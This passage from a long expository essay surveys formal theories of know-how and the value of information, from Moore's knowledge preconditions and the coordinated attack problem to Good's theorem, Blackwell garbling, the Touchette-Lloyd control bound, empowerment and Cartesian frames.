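∃a K(the agent can perform a, and performing a brings about G).

Here a stands for an action in a form the agent can execute directly. Maisy knows that dialling the combination would open the locked safe. But "dial the combination" only describes an action, and she doesn't know which action it describes. She meets Moore's condition only if there is a particular string of digits that she knows will open the safe.

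People often find out what to do partway through a longer plan, so requiring an agent to know every step before starting would be too strict. Moore's condition for longer plans is therefore recursive. An agent can achieve G if there is an action a such that it knows that, after performing a, it will be able to achieve G. Suppose Maisy knows that the combination to a safe is on a slip of paper in the desk. She doesn't yet know which digits to dial, but she knows that after reading the slip she will know which digits open the safe, so by Moore's condition she can open it.

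This requires a theory of how actions change both the world and what an agent knows. Moore's example is litmus paper, which turns red in acid. Seeing the paper's color after the test lets the agent distinguish situations in which a solution is acid from those in which it is not, which it could not distinguish before.

*Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. A patient is in pain and may have an allergy. If he has no allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If he has the allergy, surgery will certainly cure the pain, while pills may do nothing. The doctor can test for the allergy, then operate if the result is positive and prescribe pills if it is negative. She therefore knows how to cure the pain before she knows which treatment she will use. Without a test, she would know that some treatment works but would not know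 how to cure the pain.

Some planning theories require belief rather than knowledge. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* lists similar conditions, such as having a recipe for an act and being able to identify the things the act involves. It states them in terms of belief, on the grounds that knowledge is too much to require of agents who work together. This fits the case of Charlie, whose belief was true only by luck but was enough for changing a light bulb. An agent with a false belief about the method would also meet the conditions, but its attempt would fail.

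### Strategies the agent cannot follow

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what agents can bring about over time whatever other agents do. Its central formula, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G, means that agent a has a strategy that guarantees G. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) added a knowledge operator, K, to this language. K⟨⟨a⟩⟩G means that a knows it has such a strategy, but a may still not know how to achieve G, because it may not know which strategy works.

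In the corridor, K⟨⟨a⟩⟩escape is true even though the agent has no idea which door to open. The original logic lets a strategy assign any action to any state, so "open the correct door in each state" counts as a strategy. It succeeds in both L and R, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩escape is true in both, and therefore so is K⟨⟨a⟩⟩escape.

The natural repair is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot distinguish. Schobbens (2004) developed versions of the logic with this restriction. It leaves "always left" and "always right". But "always left" succeeds in L, and "always right" succeeds in R, so in each situation some uniform strategy succeeds. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩escape means only that such a strategy exists, K⟨⟨a⟩⟩escape is still true. Fervari and colleagues credit this point to Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007). The remaining mistake is the one about which door. We need a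 single uniform strategy σ that the agent knows will succeed:

∃σ K(σ brings about G), and not K∃σ(σ brings about G).

Jamroga and van der Hoek likewise distinguish an agent who knows that he has a suitable strategy from one who knows the strategy itself.

Putting ∃ before K is not enough without uniformity either. Suppose the agent starts in a hall, knowing exactly where it is, and a passage takes it at random to a corridor in state L or state R. If non-uniform strategies counted, the agent would know in the hall that "walk down the passage, then open the correct door" will get it out. Uniformity rules this strategy out because the agent can't follow it at the doors without knowing which one is correct.

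In the logic of Fervari and colleagues, an agent knows how to achieve G if it has a uniform strategy that always finishes after finitely many steps and always leaves the agent knowing that G holds. They prove that, as in Moore's theory, an agent already knows how to achieve G if it knows how to reach a position from which it will know how to achieve G. The agent might reach any of several positions, and the strategies that work from them might prescribe different actions in the same later situation. Fervari and colleagues resolve these conflicts by ordering the strategies and giving earlier ones priority, which yields a single strategy that still succeeds.

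An agent that knows p and knows q also knows that both are true, but know-how does not combine this way. As Fervari and colleagues point out, someone can know how to get drunk and know how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk.

### One plan for every case

A cook who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake, although she can't bake one now. To allow for this, Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, makes know-how conditional. Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ, and it is true if and only if

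there is a sequence of actions that, from every situation in which ψ is true, the agent can always carry out to the end, and that always ends in a situation in which φ is true.

Let ψ be "the left door leads out" and φ be "the agent is outside". Then Kh(ψ, φ) is true, because opening the left door works in every situation where ψ holds. The agent also knows how to get outside given that the right door leads out. But it does not know how to get outside given only that one of the two doors leads out, because no single sequence of actions works in both cases. Once the agent finds out which door leads out, it can use the plan it already has for that case.

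Sometimes one plan works in every situation an agent might be in. In Wang's example, an agent knows it is at one of several marked places on a floor plan, but not which one. Moving right and then up leads to safety from all of them, so the agent doesn't need to find out where it started.

Wang's definition differs from ordinary usage in several ways. The sequence of actions is fixed in advance, so the doctor who tests before treating does not count as knowing how to cure the patient. The logic of Fervari, Wang and colleagues removes that limitation. The empty sequence counts as a plan, so people count as knowing how to digest food by doing nothing, though Wang shows how to exclude goals that the condition already guarantees. He also notes a new kind of logical omniscience, in which an agent counts as knowing how if some sequence of its actions would work, even if it would never find that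 sequence.

*Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) weakens this assumption by allowing an agent to be unaware of some of its actions, or unable to tell a plan that works from one that doesn't. For example, a driver may remember two routes to a town but not which one is closed. The open route would get her there, but she does not know how to get there because she can't tell which route is open.

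### Know-how in groups

Naumov and Tao extend know-how to groups that act by voting. They treat two situations as indistinguishable to a group when no member can tell them apart, so the group knows whatever its members could work out by pooling their information. A group knows how to achieve φ if one combination of its members' votes leads to φ from every situation the group cannot rule out, however everyone else votes. The definition covers a single round of voting.

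In one of their examples, three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, vote left or right, and the majority decides. The situation is 1, 2 or 3. Voting left achieves the goal in situation 1, and voting right achieves it in situations 2 and 3. Neither *a* nor *b* can tell 1 from 2, and neither *b* nor *c* can tell 2 from 3. Suppose the actual situation is 2. Any two agents can force the result, but *a* and *b* do not know how to achieve the goal, because for all they know the situation is 1 and they should vote left. Agents *b* and *c* cannot tell 2 from 3, but they know how to achieve the goal because voting right works in both. Agents *a* and *c* also know how, because *a* can rule out 3 and *c* can rule out 1, so by pooling their information they know that the situation is 2.

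Naumov and Tao assume that agents remember only what their current state records. An agent that chose the action leading to one of two similar forks may therefore not know which fork it has reached. It would know if its state also recorded its last action.

### The cost of checking

Determining whether an agent has such an ability can take a great deal of computation, even with a complete description of the agent and its environment. Under Wang's definition, one plan has to work from every starting situation, and the agent cannot adjust it along the way. A program that searches for a plan therefore has to track the set of all situations the agent might be in after each action, and twenty situations can form about a million different sets.

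Areces and colleagues report that checking a formula of Wang's logic against a given model is *PSpace-complete*. A program can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but it is as hard as any problem that can be solved this way. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems. The check is harder still if each action uses resources and the plan must stay within a limit.

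In the logic of Areces and colleagues, the same check takes only polynomial time. But whoever builds the model must already specify which plans each agent is aware of and which it cannot tell apart, so the program does not have to search for a plan. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Tiplea, 2011) proves that no algorithm can answer the question in every case for teams whose members see different things and remember everything they have seen.

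### Why an agent must know the conditions of its actions

The instructions for Moses's cash machine mention only the customer's balance, but the machine must refuse to pay unless it knows that the customer is in credit. This follows from what Moses calls the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, which has a short proof.

A *point* is a moment in one of a system's possible histories. A fact φ is *necessary* for an action if φ is true at every point where the agent performs the action. Moses calls an action *conscious* if the agent's internal state determines whether the agent performs it. The term implies nothing about awareness. The theorem is that if φ is necessary for a conscious action, then the agent knows φ whenever it performs the action.

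The reasoning is the same as for the machine that refused Alice. If the agent performed the action at some point x without knowing φ, then φ would be false at some point y that the agent could not distinguish from x. Its internal state would be the same at both points, so it would also perform the action at y, and φ would not be necessary for the action.

The proof does not depend on what the agent is made of or how it gets its information. Moses applies the principle to a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh. Its stinging cells must have some way to tell that flesh from everything else.

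What an agent knows depends on which histories are possible, as well as on the signals it receives. In another of Moses's examples, four agents stand in a row, each with a number, and the agent at one end must print the largest number and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and its neighbor sends it the number 100, which is the largest. The first agent does not yet know this if agents report only their own numbers, but it does if each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the number it has received from farther along the row. If there might be a fifth agent, even learning all four numbers is not enough. The first agent can also learn from silence. If agents forward every new, larger number without delay and none arrives, it can eventually conclude that no larger number exists. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) uses Moses's principle to study what agents learn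 from messages that nobody sends.

Because the theorem uses the thin notion of knowledge, it gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct action. An agent may have information it cannot yet use, as with the sign in cipher. Moses therefore says that designers must both get the information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that the information is there.

### Two generals

The principle has a surprising consequence when agents must act together. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack without hearing from the other.

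Suppose general A sends general B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so A cannot safely attack. If B sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. As Halpern explains in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, each further acknowledgement that arrives adds another level of knowledge, but never enough for the generals to attack.

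To see why, suppose some set of rules did lead the generals to attack, but only ever together. Of the histories in which they attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. Suppose the enemy had instead captured the last messenger to get through, and every later one. The sender of that last message would notice no difference, so he would still attack. Since they attack only together, the other general would attack too. They would then have attacked with one fewer delivered message, which is impossible because the chosen history already had the fewest.

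The generals lack *common knowledge*, which Moses's principle shows they need in order to attack. A fact is common knowledge between them when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on at every depth. Suppose φ is necessary for A's attack. It is then also necessary for B's attack, because B attacks only when A does. By the principle, each general must know φ when he attacks. "A knows φ" is therefore also necessary for A's attack, and so for B's, which means that B must know that A knows φ. The argument can be repeated without end, so φ must be common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that whenever generals following a correct set of rules attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

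Unreliable messengers cannot create this common knowledge, even if they all arrive. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation that can be reached from the actual one by a chain in which at least one general cannot tell each situation from the next. Such a chain leads from a situation where many messages were delivered to one where none were, and there neither general has a reason to attack.

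Acting in a fixed order requires much less knowledge. If B only has to attack some time after A, B must know that A knew φ, which he can learn from a single delivered message. Common knowledge becomes necessary when neither general may ever attack without the other.

### When probable belief is enough

All of these logics of know-how require a strategy that is certain to succeed. An agent that has listened once at the doors, and so escapes 85 per cent of the time, does not know how to escape, and neither does an agent that has heard nothing and escapes half the time. The logics cannot express the difference between them. Most real agents act on probable belief, and some of the results change a great deal when a small chance of failure is acceptable.

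Suppose the generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. They must hold back if either was against attacking at the start, and they must attack if both were in favor and every messenger arrives. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) study a method that Varghese and Lynch published in 1996. One general secretly picks a random number k between 1 and R and includes it in his messages. Each general tracks how many levels deep his knowledge goes: that both are in favor, that both know this, and so on. After the last round, each general attacks if he knows k and has reached at least level k.

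The two generals' levels never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if their levels differ and k equals the higher one. With R rounds, an enemy who chooses which messengers to capture without knowing k can make this happen with a probability of at most 1/R. After 100 rounds, the risk that one general attacks alone is therefore at most 1 per cent. But the generals may also fail to attack when they should. If no messenger gets through after round 50, they attack only about half the time.

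Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method has a lower risk of disagreement than 1/R, which slightly improves on Varghese and Lynch's bound of 1/(R + 1). Their proof uses a chain of histories like the one used to prove that the generals cannot coordinate an attack if they need certainty. At one end, where no messages arrive, the probability of attack must be 0, and at the other end it must be 1. A general who cannot tell two neighboring histories apart attacks with the same probability in both. Within one history, the two generals' probabilities can differ by at most the permitted risk of disagreement, ε. The probability of attack must therefore rise from 0 to 1 in R steps of at most ε each, so ε must be at least 1/R.

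Moses's principle has a probabilistic counterpart too. Suppose the bank lets its cash machine make mistakes, as long as at least 99 per cent of its payments go to customers in credit. For each internal state m, let b(m) be the probability that the customer is in credit, given m. If the machine's decision depends only on m, then

Pr(in credit | machine pays) = Σ Pr(m | machine pays) b(m),

where the sum is over all internal states. The right-hand side is the machine's average confidence when it pays, so that average must be at least 0.99. Its confidence need not be so high every time. It could make nine payments with certainty and a tenth with a confidence of 0.9. But it cannot often pay when it is in serious doubt, because at most one payment in ten can have a confidence of 0.9 or less. Zamir and Moses prove the general result in *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020): if an agent may be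 wrong in at most a fraction ε² of its actions, then in at least a fraction 1 − ε of them its confidence must be at least 1 − ε.

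## What information adds to choice and control

An agent that acts on probabilistic beliefs can ask how much a signal would help before it spends resources to get it. Decision theorists measure this by *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of the values the agent assigns to the possible outcomes. Control theorists often instead measure the entropy that remains in the outcome after the agent acts.

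### The value of a signal

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) uses the standard definition, on which the value of information is expected utility with the information minus expected utility without it. If u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s, and y is the signal, then

VoI = Σ p(y) maxₐ Σ p(s | y) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σ p(s) u(a, s),

where the outer sum is over signals and the inner sums are over states. In the first term the agent chooses the best action for each signal. In the second it has to choose one action without any signal.

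If escaping through one of the two doors is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, expected utility equals the chance of escape. A signal that always identifies the correct door raises this from 0.5 to 1, so its value is 0.5. A signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time raises it to 0.8, so its value is 0.3. The weaker signal sometimes harms an agent that would otherwise have opened the left door. The agent loses an escape 10 per cent of the time, when the left door leads out but the signal points to the right-hand one. It gains an escape 40 per cent of the time, when the right-hand door leads out and the signal is correct, which leaves a net gain of 0.3.

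A signal that cannot change the agent's choice has no value. Suppose the agent already gives the left door a probability of 0.9, and the 80 per cent signal points right. The probability that the signal points right and the left door leads out is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the right door. The agent should still open the left door, as it would have without the signal. The signal therefore has no value, although it carries about 0.10 bits of information about the doors. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality* gives a similar example from insurance, in which a small piece of news about the risk of loss has no value to a person who is not buying insurance, because she still won't buy any.

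### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Torsell points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson published a forerunner of Good's argument in 1931.

Good's agent has a precise probability for every relevant proposition and always maximizes expected utility. When it learns something, its new probability for each proposition is its earlier probability for that proposition given what it has learned. The observation must not use up anything the agent values or affect anything on which the success of the agent's actions depends.

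The proof, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out in a few lines, compares two sums. Since p(y) p(s | y) = p(s, y), the expected utility of choosing after the signal is

Σ maxₐ Σ p(s, y) u(a, s),

with the outer sum over signals and the inner sum over states. The expected utility of choosing now is

maxₐ Σ Σ p(s, y) u(a, s).

Let a* be the best action for an agent that has to choose now. For each signal y, the best action given y contributes at least as much to total expected utility as a* does. This holds for every signal, so choosing after seeing the signal is at least as good overall as choosing now. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total net income. Setting a tax regime for each state separately is at least as good as setting one national regime, because the government could always pick the same regime everywhere.

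The signal at the doors is correct 80 per cent of the time, so each matching pair of door and signal has probability 0.4 and each mismatched pair has probability 0.1. An agent that follows the signal succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. An agent that always opens the left door succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

### When free information does harm

Good's proof is valid, but in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls its conclusion clearly false as a general claim about informed decisions. The exceptions are situations that violate one of Good's assumptions.

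One is that looking affects what happens only through the agent's own choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that other people's responses can make gathering information harmful. For example, suppose two friends each own a sealed box, and exactly one of the boxes contains £100. Each values a sum of money at its square root, so £50 for certain is worth 7.07 to them, while an even chance of £100 is worth only 5. Both would therefore agree to split the money. But suppose one of them first peeks into her box, and the other sees her do it. She would now agree to a split only if her box were empty, so he refuses, and her expected utility falls from 7.07 to 5. The loss comes from his knowing that she looked. If she could peek without his suspecting it, her expected utility would rise to about 8.54, because she would split when her box was empty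 and keep the £100 when it was not.

Good also assumes precise probabilities. An agent has *imprecise credences* if it has a range of probabilities for something and no single best estimate. Suppose a stranger names one of the two doors, and the agent has no idea how reliable he is, so the probability that he is right could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility over this range, and it can also stay in the corridor, which is worth 0.4. If it doesn't listen, it opens the left door, which is worth 0.5 however reliable the stranger is. If it listens and hears "left", the probability that the left door leads out is the stranger's reliability. Each door now has a lowest expected utility of 0, so the agent stays in the corridor. It does the same if it hears "right". The agent can therefore predict that listening will leave it with 0.4 instead of 0.5,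 even though listening doesn't reduce any of the payoffs.

The agent could avoid this loss if it could commit in advance to opening the left door whatever the stranger told it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves more generally that, for an agent that uses the lowest-expected-utility rule, free information never has negative value if the agent can adopt a policy that ignores the signal, but it can have negative value if the agent must act on the signal. A precise agent doesn't need the commitment, because after each signal it still prefers the action its best advance plan prescribed.

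Ahmed and Salow's most unusual counterexample, which involves neither other people nor imprecise credences, uses an unmarked clock with a single hand that points in one of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can reliably locate the hand only to within one position, so if it is at 53 she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely and buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she gives "even" a probability of two thirds, because two of the three positions are even, so she buys that bet and loses. She can work out in advance that the same thing will happen wherever the hand is, so she should refuse to look.

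She can't correct the error because she doesn't know exactly what she has learned. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. Good's proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, but here the evidence she gets when the hand is at 52 overlaps with the evidence she gets when it is at 53. Perception may not work this way. Ahmed and Salow discuss the objection that she would probably give most of her credence to the middle position and so buy the winning bet. But even on their description, she always buys the losing bet, so her bets carry a full bit of information about whether the position is odd or even, and a friend who knew the setup could win every time by betting against her.

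### Comparing one signal with another

The value of a signal depends on what the agent wants and what it can do, but sometimes one signal is at least as good as another for every purpose. David Blackwell worked out when this happens. A *channel* specifies the probability of each signal in each state. One channel is a degraded copy, or *garbling*, of another if someone who sees only the output of the second could reproduce the first by processing that output, perhaps adding noise. In symbols, μ is a garbling of κ if there is some further channel λ such that

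μ(y | s) = Σ λ(y | z) κ(z | s),

where the sum is over the outputs z of κ. As *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) explains, Blackwell showed in 1953 that κ gives a rational agent at least as much expected reward as μ in every decision problem if and only if μ is a garbling of κ.

Half of the theorem is easy to see, because an agent that has κ can run κ's output through λ and then do whatever it would have done with μ. In the corridor, an agent whose listening is right 85 per cent of the time can reverse one report in fourteen at random, which makes its reports right exactly 80 per cent of the time. Because it could do this, the 85 per cent signal is at least as good as the 80 per cent signal for every purpose. The less obvious half is that if μ is not a garbling of κ, an agent does better with μ in at least one decision problem.

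Signals with the same mutual information can differ in value, as two listens and one more reliable listen did in the corridor, and which signal is better can depend on the problem. The 80 per cent signal carries 0.278 bits about the doors. So does a signal that identifies the correct door with certainty 27.8 per cent of the time and is otherwise blank. With the second signal, the agent has to guess whenever it gets a blank, so it escapes 0.278 + 0.722/2, or about 64 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent with the first. Now suppose the right door is still worth 1, but the wrong door is worth −10 and staying in the corridor is worth 0. Following the 80 per cent signal would yield 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so the agent stays put and gains nothing from the signal. With the second signal, it opens a door only when it is certain, and gets 0.278 on average. Each signal is better in one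 of the two problems, so neither is a garbling of the other.

An agent can even do worse with more bits. If the second signal named the correct door 40 per cent of the time, it would carry 0.4 bits, but in the original problem the agent would escape only 70 per cent of the time. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives a worked example with one decision-maker in which some changes to a noisy channel raise expected utility while lowering mutual information. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which ranks two channels only when one is a garbling of the other. A garbling never carries more mutual information than the original, but a channel that carries more mutual information is not always more useful. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) concludes that we cannot in general choose between channels by their information capacities unless we say how we will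 use them.

Engineers rank communication channels by capacity, which makes sense for them because a sender can encode a message to suit the channel. An agent observing its environment usually has no sender to do this. Claude Shannon proposed an ordering of channels that allows recoding at both the input and the output. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) repeats an example from Rauh and colleagues (2017) in which a channel that ranks higher in Shannon's order is not more useful in Blackwell's sense.

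### Regulation and requisite variety

A regulator tries to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), modeled this as a game. A disturbance takes one of several values, the regulator sees which one and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby assumed that, if the regulator always made the same response, different disturbances would produce different outcomes. His *law of requisite variety* is that

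number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

If there are six possible disturbances and two responses, the regulator must use one of the responses for at least three disturbances. Those three produce three different outcomes, so the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below three, which is six divided by two. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so each extra bit of variety in the responses can remove at most one bit of variety from the outcomes.

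In the corridor example, the disturbance is which door leads out. An agent that can open only the left door escapes only if that door leads out, while an agent that can open either door can escape in both cases. But Ashby's regulator sees the disturbance perfectly, so only its range of responses limits it. The uninformed agent in the corridor has enough responses but doesn't know which one to use. Requisite variety is therefore necessary for perfect regulation but not sufficient.

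The assumption about different outcomes matters too. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the website Principia Cybernetica, describes a bacterium that has only two actions, increasing and decreasing its rate of random movement, yet copes with a complex environment of foods and poisons. Two actions are enough because many positions are equally good for the bacterium, and a few blind moves will usually bring it to one of them.

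### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd replaced Ashby's perfectly informed regulator with one that may see the state only dimly. They first stated their result in a short paper in 2000, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and gave a more detailed proof in 2004. Let X be the initial state of the system, C the controller's action, and X′ the final state. A *blind* controller (engineers say "open-loop") chooses its action independently of X. A controller with *feedback* lets its action depend on X, perhaps through a noisy sensor. The bound is

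H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller with the same actions could achieve from any initial distribution. Each bit of information the controller uses can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than blind control could.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, looks at each action separately. Take all the occasions on which the controller chooses action c. On those occasions the initial state has the distribution p(x | c), and the controller does the same thing as a blind controller that always chooses c. It therefore cannot reduce the entropy by more than B, which gives

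H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − B.

Averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − B. The entropy of the final state is at least as large for someone who doesn't know which action the controller took, so H(X′) ≥ H(X | C) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information I(X; C).

To apply the bound to the doors, let X be the door that leads out and C the door the agent chooses, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Let the outcome X′ be X XOR C, which is 0 if the two match (the agent escapes) and 1 if they differ. If the doors are equally likely, any blind choice leaves X′ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. B = 0 here because a fixed choice only relabels the states, and choosing at random can never reduce the entropy more than the best fixed choice does.

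Now let the agent follow the 80 per cent signal. X′ is 0 with probability 0.8, so its entropy is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits.

The agent has removed 0.278 bits of uncertainty, which is exactly the limit, because the mutual information between the door that leads out and the door it chooses is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Touchette and Lloyd work through this problem, which they describe as a "controlled-NOT" gate, for a sensor with any error rate.

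A controller can also waste information. If the left door has a prior probability of 0.9, an agent that follows the 80 per cent signal raises the entropy of the outcome from 0.47 to 0.72 bits, even though its actions share 0.10 bits of information with the state. It would do better to ignore the signal and open the left door, as the earlier calculation of the signal's value showed.

Touchette and Lloyd's study of proportional controllers, which correct an error in proportion to its measured size, gives a subtler case of wasted information. Suppose a position X varies around a target at zero, and both X and the sensor's noise follow bell curves with variance 1. The sensor reading then carries half a bit of information about X. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, it replaces X with the noise, so the variance is still 1 and the information is wasted. If it subtracts only half the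 reading, the variance falls to 1/2. This lowers the position's entropy by exactly half a bit, so the controller has used all the information in the reading.

It is easy to miss that B covers every initial distribution, not just the actual one. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes an environment that shows why this matters. States and actions are both five-bit strings. If the action matches the state, the result is 00000. Otherwise, the result is a random string other than 00000. Suppose the initial state is one of two strings with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that sees which string it is can match it every time, and the final entropy is zero. The best blind controller matches half the time and ends with about 3.5 bits of entropy. From the same start, one bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still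 holds, because a blind controller that starts from a single known string can match it and keep the entropy at zero, so B = 0. The informed controller reduces entropy by 1 bit, which is within the limit.

For unstable systems, B can be negative, and the controller then needs information just to keep entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd simulated control of the logistic map, a simple equation whose solutions can be chaotic. At one setting, small differences in position grow by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, which adds about 0.59 bits of entropy. The controller must therefore gather at least that much information per step to hold the system within a fixed range. In runs with about 10,000 trajectories and a sensor that rounded off its measurements, the controller came close to this limit but did not beat it.

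The bound has a physical counterpart in Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by watching them and opening a small door at the right moments. *Do-Divergence* uses a related theorem to show that a demon must act on at least n bits of information about n molecules to move them all to one side of a container. Touchette and Lloyd apply their own bound to heat and show that each bit a controller uses lets it extract at most k T ln 2 more heat from a system at temperature T than blind control would, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

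All of these results concern uncertainty about the outcome, not whether the agent succeeds. An agent that always chose the wrong door would reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it.

### From reducing entropy to having a model

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, presented the bound as a partial answer to whether an agent that reliably brings about some outcome must model its environment. If a policy reduces entropy by more than B, the mutual information between its actions and the initial state must be at least the excess, in bits. The bound also applies to suboptimal policies, whereas the good regulator theorem concerns optimal regulators.

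The post uses noise reduction as an example. Earplugs reduce the sound that reaches a person's ears without carrying any information about that sound, so quiet alone is no evidence that a device models the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse, and their internal state shares a great deal of information with the source. To infer such modelling from the quiet a device achieves, someone would first have to work out how much quiet the best device could achieve with no information about the sound.

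The inference often gives only a weak minimum. In the main example, a computer picks a random five-bit string. The output is 00000 if the player enters the same string, and the computer's string otherwise. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, and B is 1 bit. The bound therefore implies that the player uses at least 1.17 bits, when it actually uses 4. *Proof Explained* shows that an observer can get a higher minimum by changing the starting conditions. If all the computer's strings end in 1, the same player reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, and the bound implies at least 3 bits.

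An agent can have information about its environment without reducing entropy. A player who sees all five bits and always enters the opposite string shares 5 bits with the state but achieves nothing. The post suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. In the corridor, a wire from a perfect sensor to the door locks would meet the mutual information requirement, since it would carry one bit and open the correct door every time. But the wire does not predict what would happen if someone opened the other door, so it does not have a world model in the narrow sense. *Proof Explained* lists as a topic for further work a theorem about whether a policy models the environment's dynamics and not just its current state.

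The bound can also miss information that an agent clearly has. In *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026), an agent has to go outside suitably equipped for the weather. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, it must know something about whether it is raining. But an agent can also make the outcome very predictable without any information, by always staying at home, so B is too large for the bound to imply anything about the successful agent. The post therefore replaces entropy with the distance between the actual distribution of outcomes and a goal distribution, and compares the agent with less informed policies that pursue the same goal. Staying at home then no longer counts as an achievement, and improving on the less informed policies again requires a corresponding amount of information, up to a correction term. The goal can itself be unpredictable, as when a good poker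 player varies her play because opponents could exploit a fixed pattern.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of how much influence an agent has that does not depend on what it wants. They defined *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later states. In a known state s, this is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the action, S′ is the later state, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. If every action has a certain effect, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different later states the agent can reach.

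Suppose one of two doors leads out, and the later state records only whether the agent is out or locked in. Whichever door leads out, opening the left door and opening the right door produce different results, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. But if the agent doesn't know which door leads out, and each is equally likely, we have to average the two cases before calculating the capacity. Opening either door then leads out with probability one half, so the agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcomes and its empowerment is zero.

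In general, for an agent with internal state m, the relevant channel is

p(s′ | a, m) = Σ p(s | m) p(s′ | s, a),

with the sum over the states s. Averaging channels in this way can never give a capacity above the average of their separate capacities, so ignorance of the state can reduce empowerment but not increase it. If the agent has heard the 80 per cent signal, one door leads out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and its empowerment is 0.278 bits, the same amount of entropy that feedback removed.

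The calculation for a known state measures something close to what Schwarz called effective ability, and the calculation from the agent's internal state measures something closer to transparent ability. If the agent must fix its sequence of actions in advance, like the plans in Wang's logic, it has no influence over whether it escapes, even if it listens first.

Empowerment also depends on what the later state includes. If it includes which door the agent opened, an agent that doesn't know which door leads out still has an empowerment of 1 bit, because it can choose which door to open.

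## Why an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact

The agent in the corridor might find out which door leads out, but it can't change which door that is. It can choose which door to open, but it can't base that choice on already knowing which door it will open. Using the framework in *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) proves that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, provided its environment has at least one option.

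### Options, environments and worlds

A *Cartesian frame* has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world a·e to each pair of options. We can picture it as a table with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option. An agent's option can be a whole policy, such as "listen, then open the door the sound suggests". A *fact* is the set S of possible worlds in which it holds.

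The agent can *ensure* S if it has an option a such that a·e is in S for every e. It can *prevent* S if it has an option a such that a·e is outside S for every e. If it can do both, S is *controllable*. S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option a such that, for every e,

a·e = a₀·e if a·e is in S, and a·e = a₁·e if a·e is not in S.

In other words, the agent can act like a₀ when the fact holds and like a₁ when it does not.

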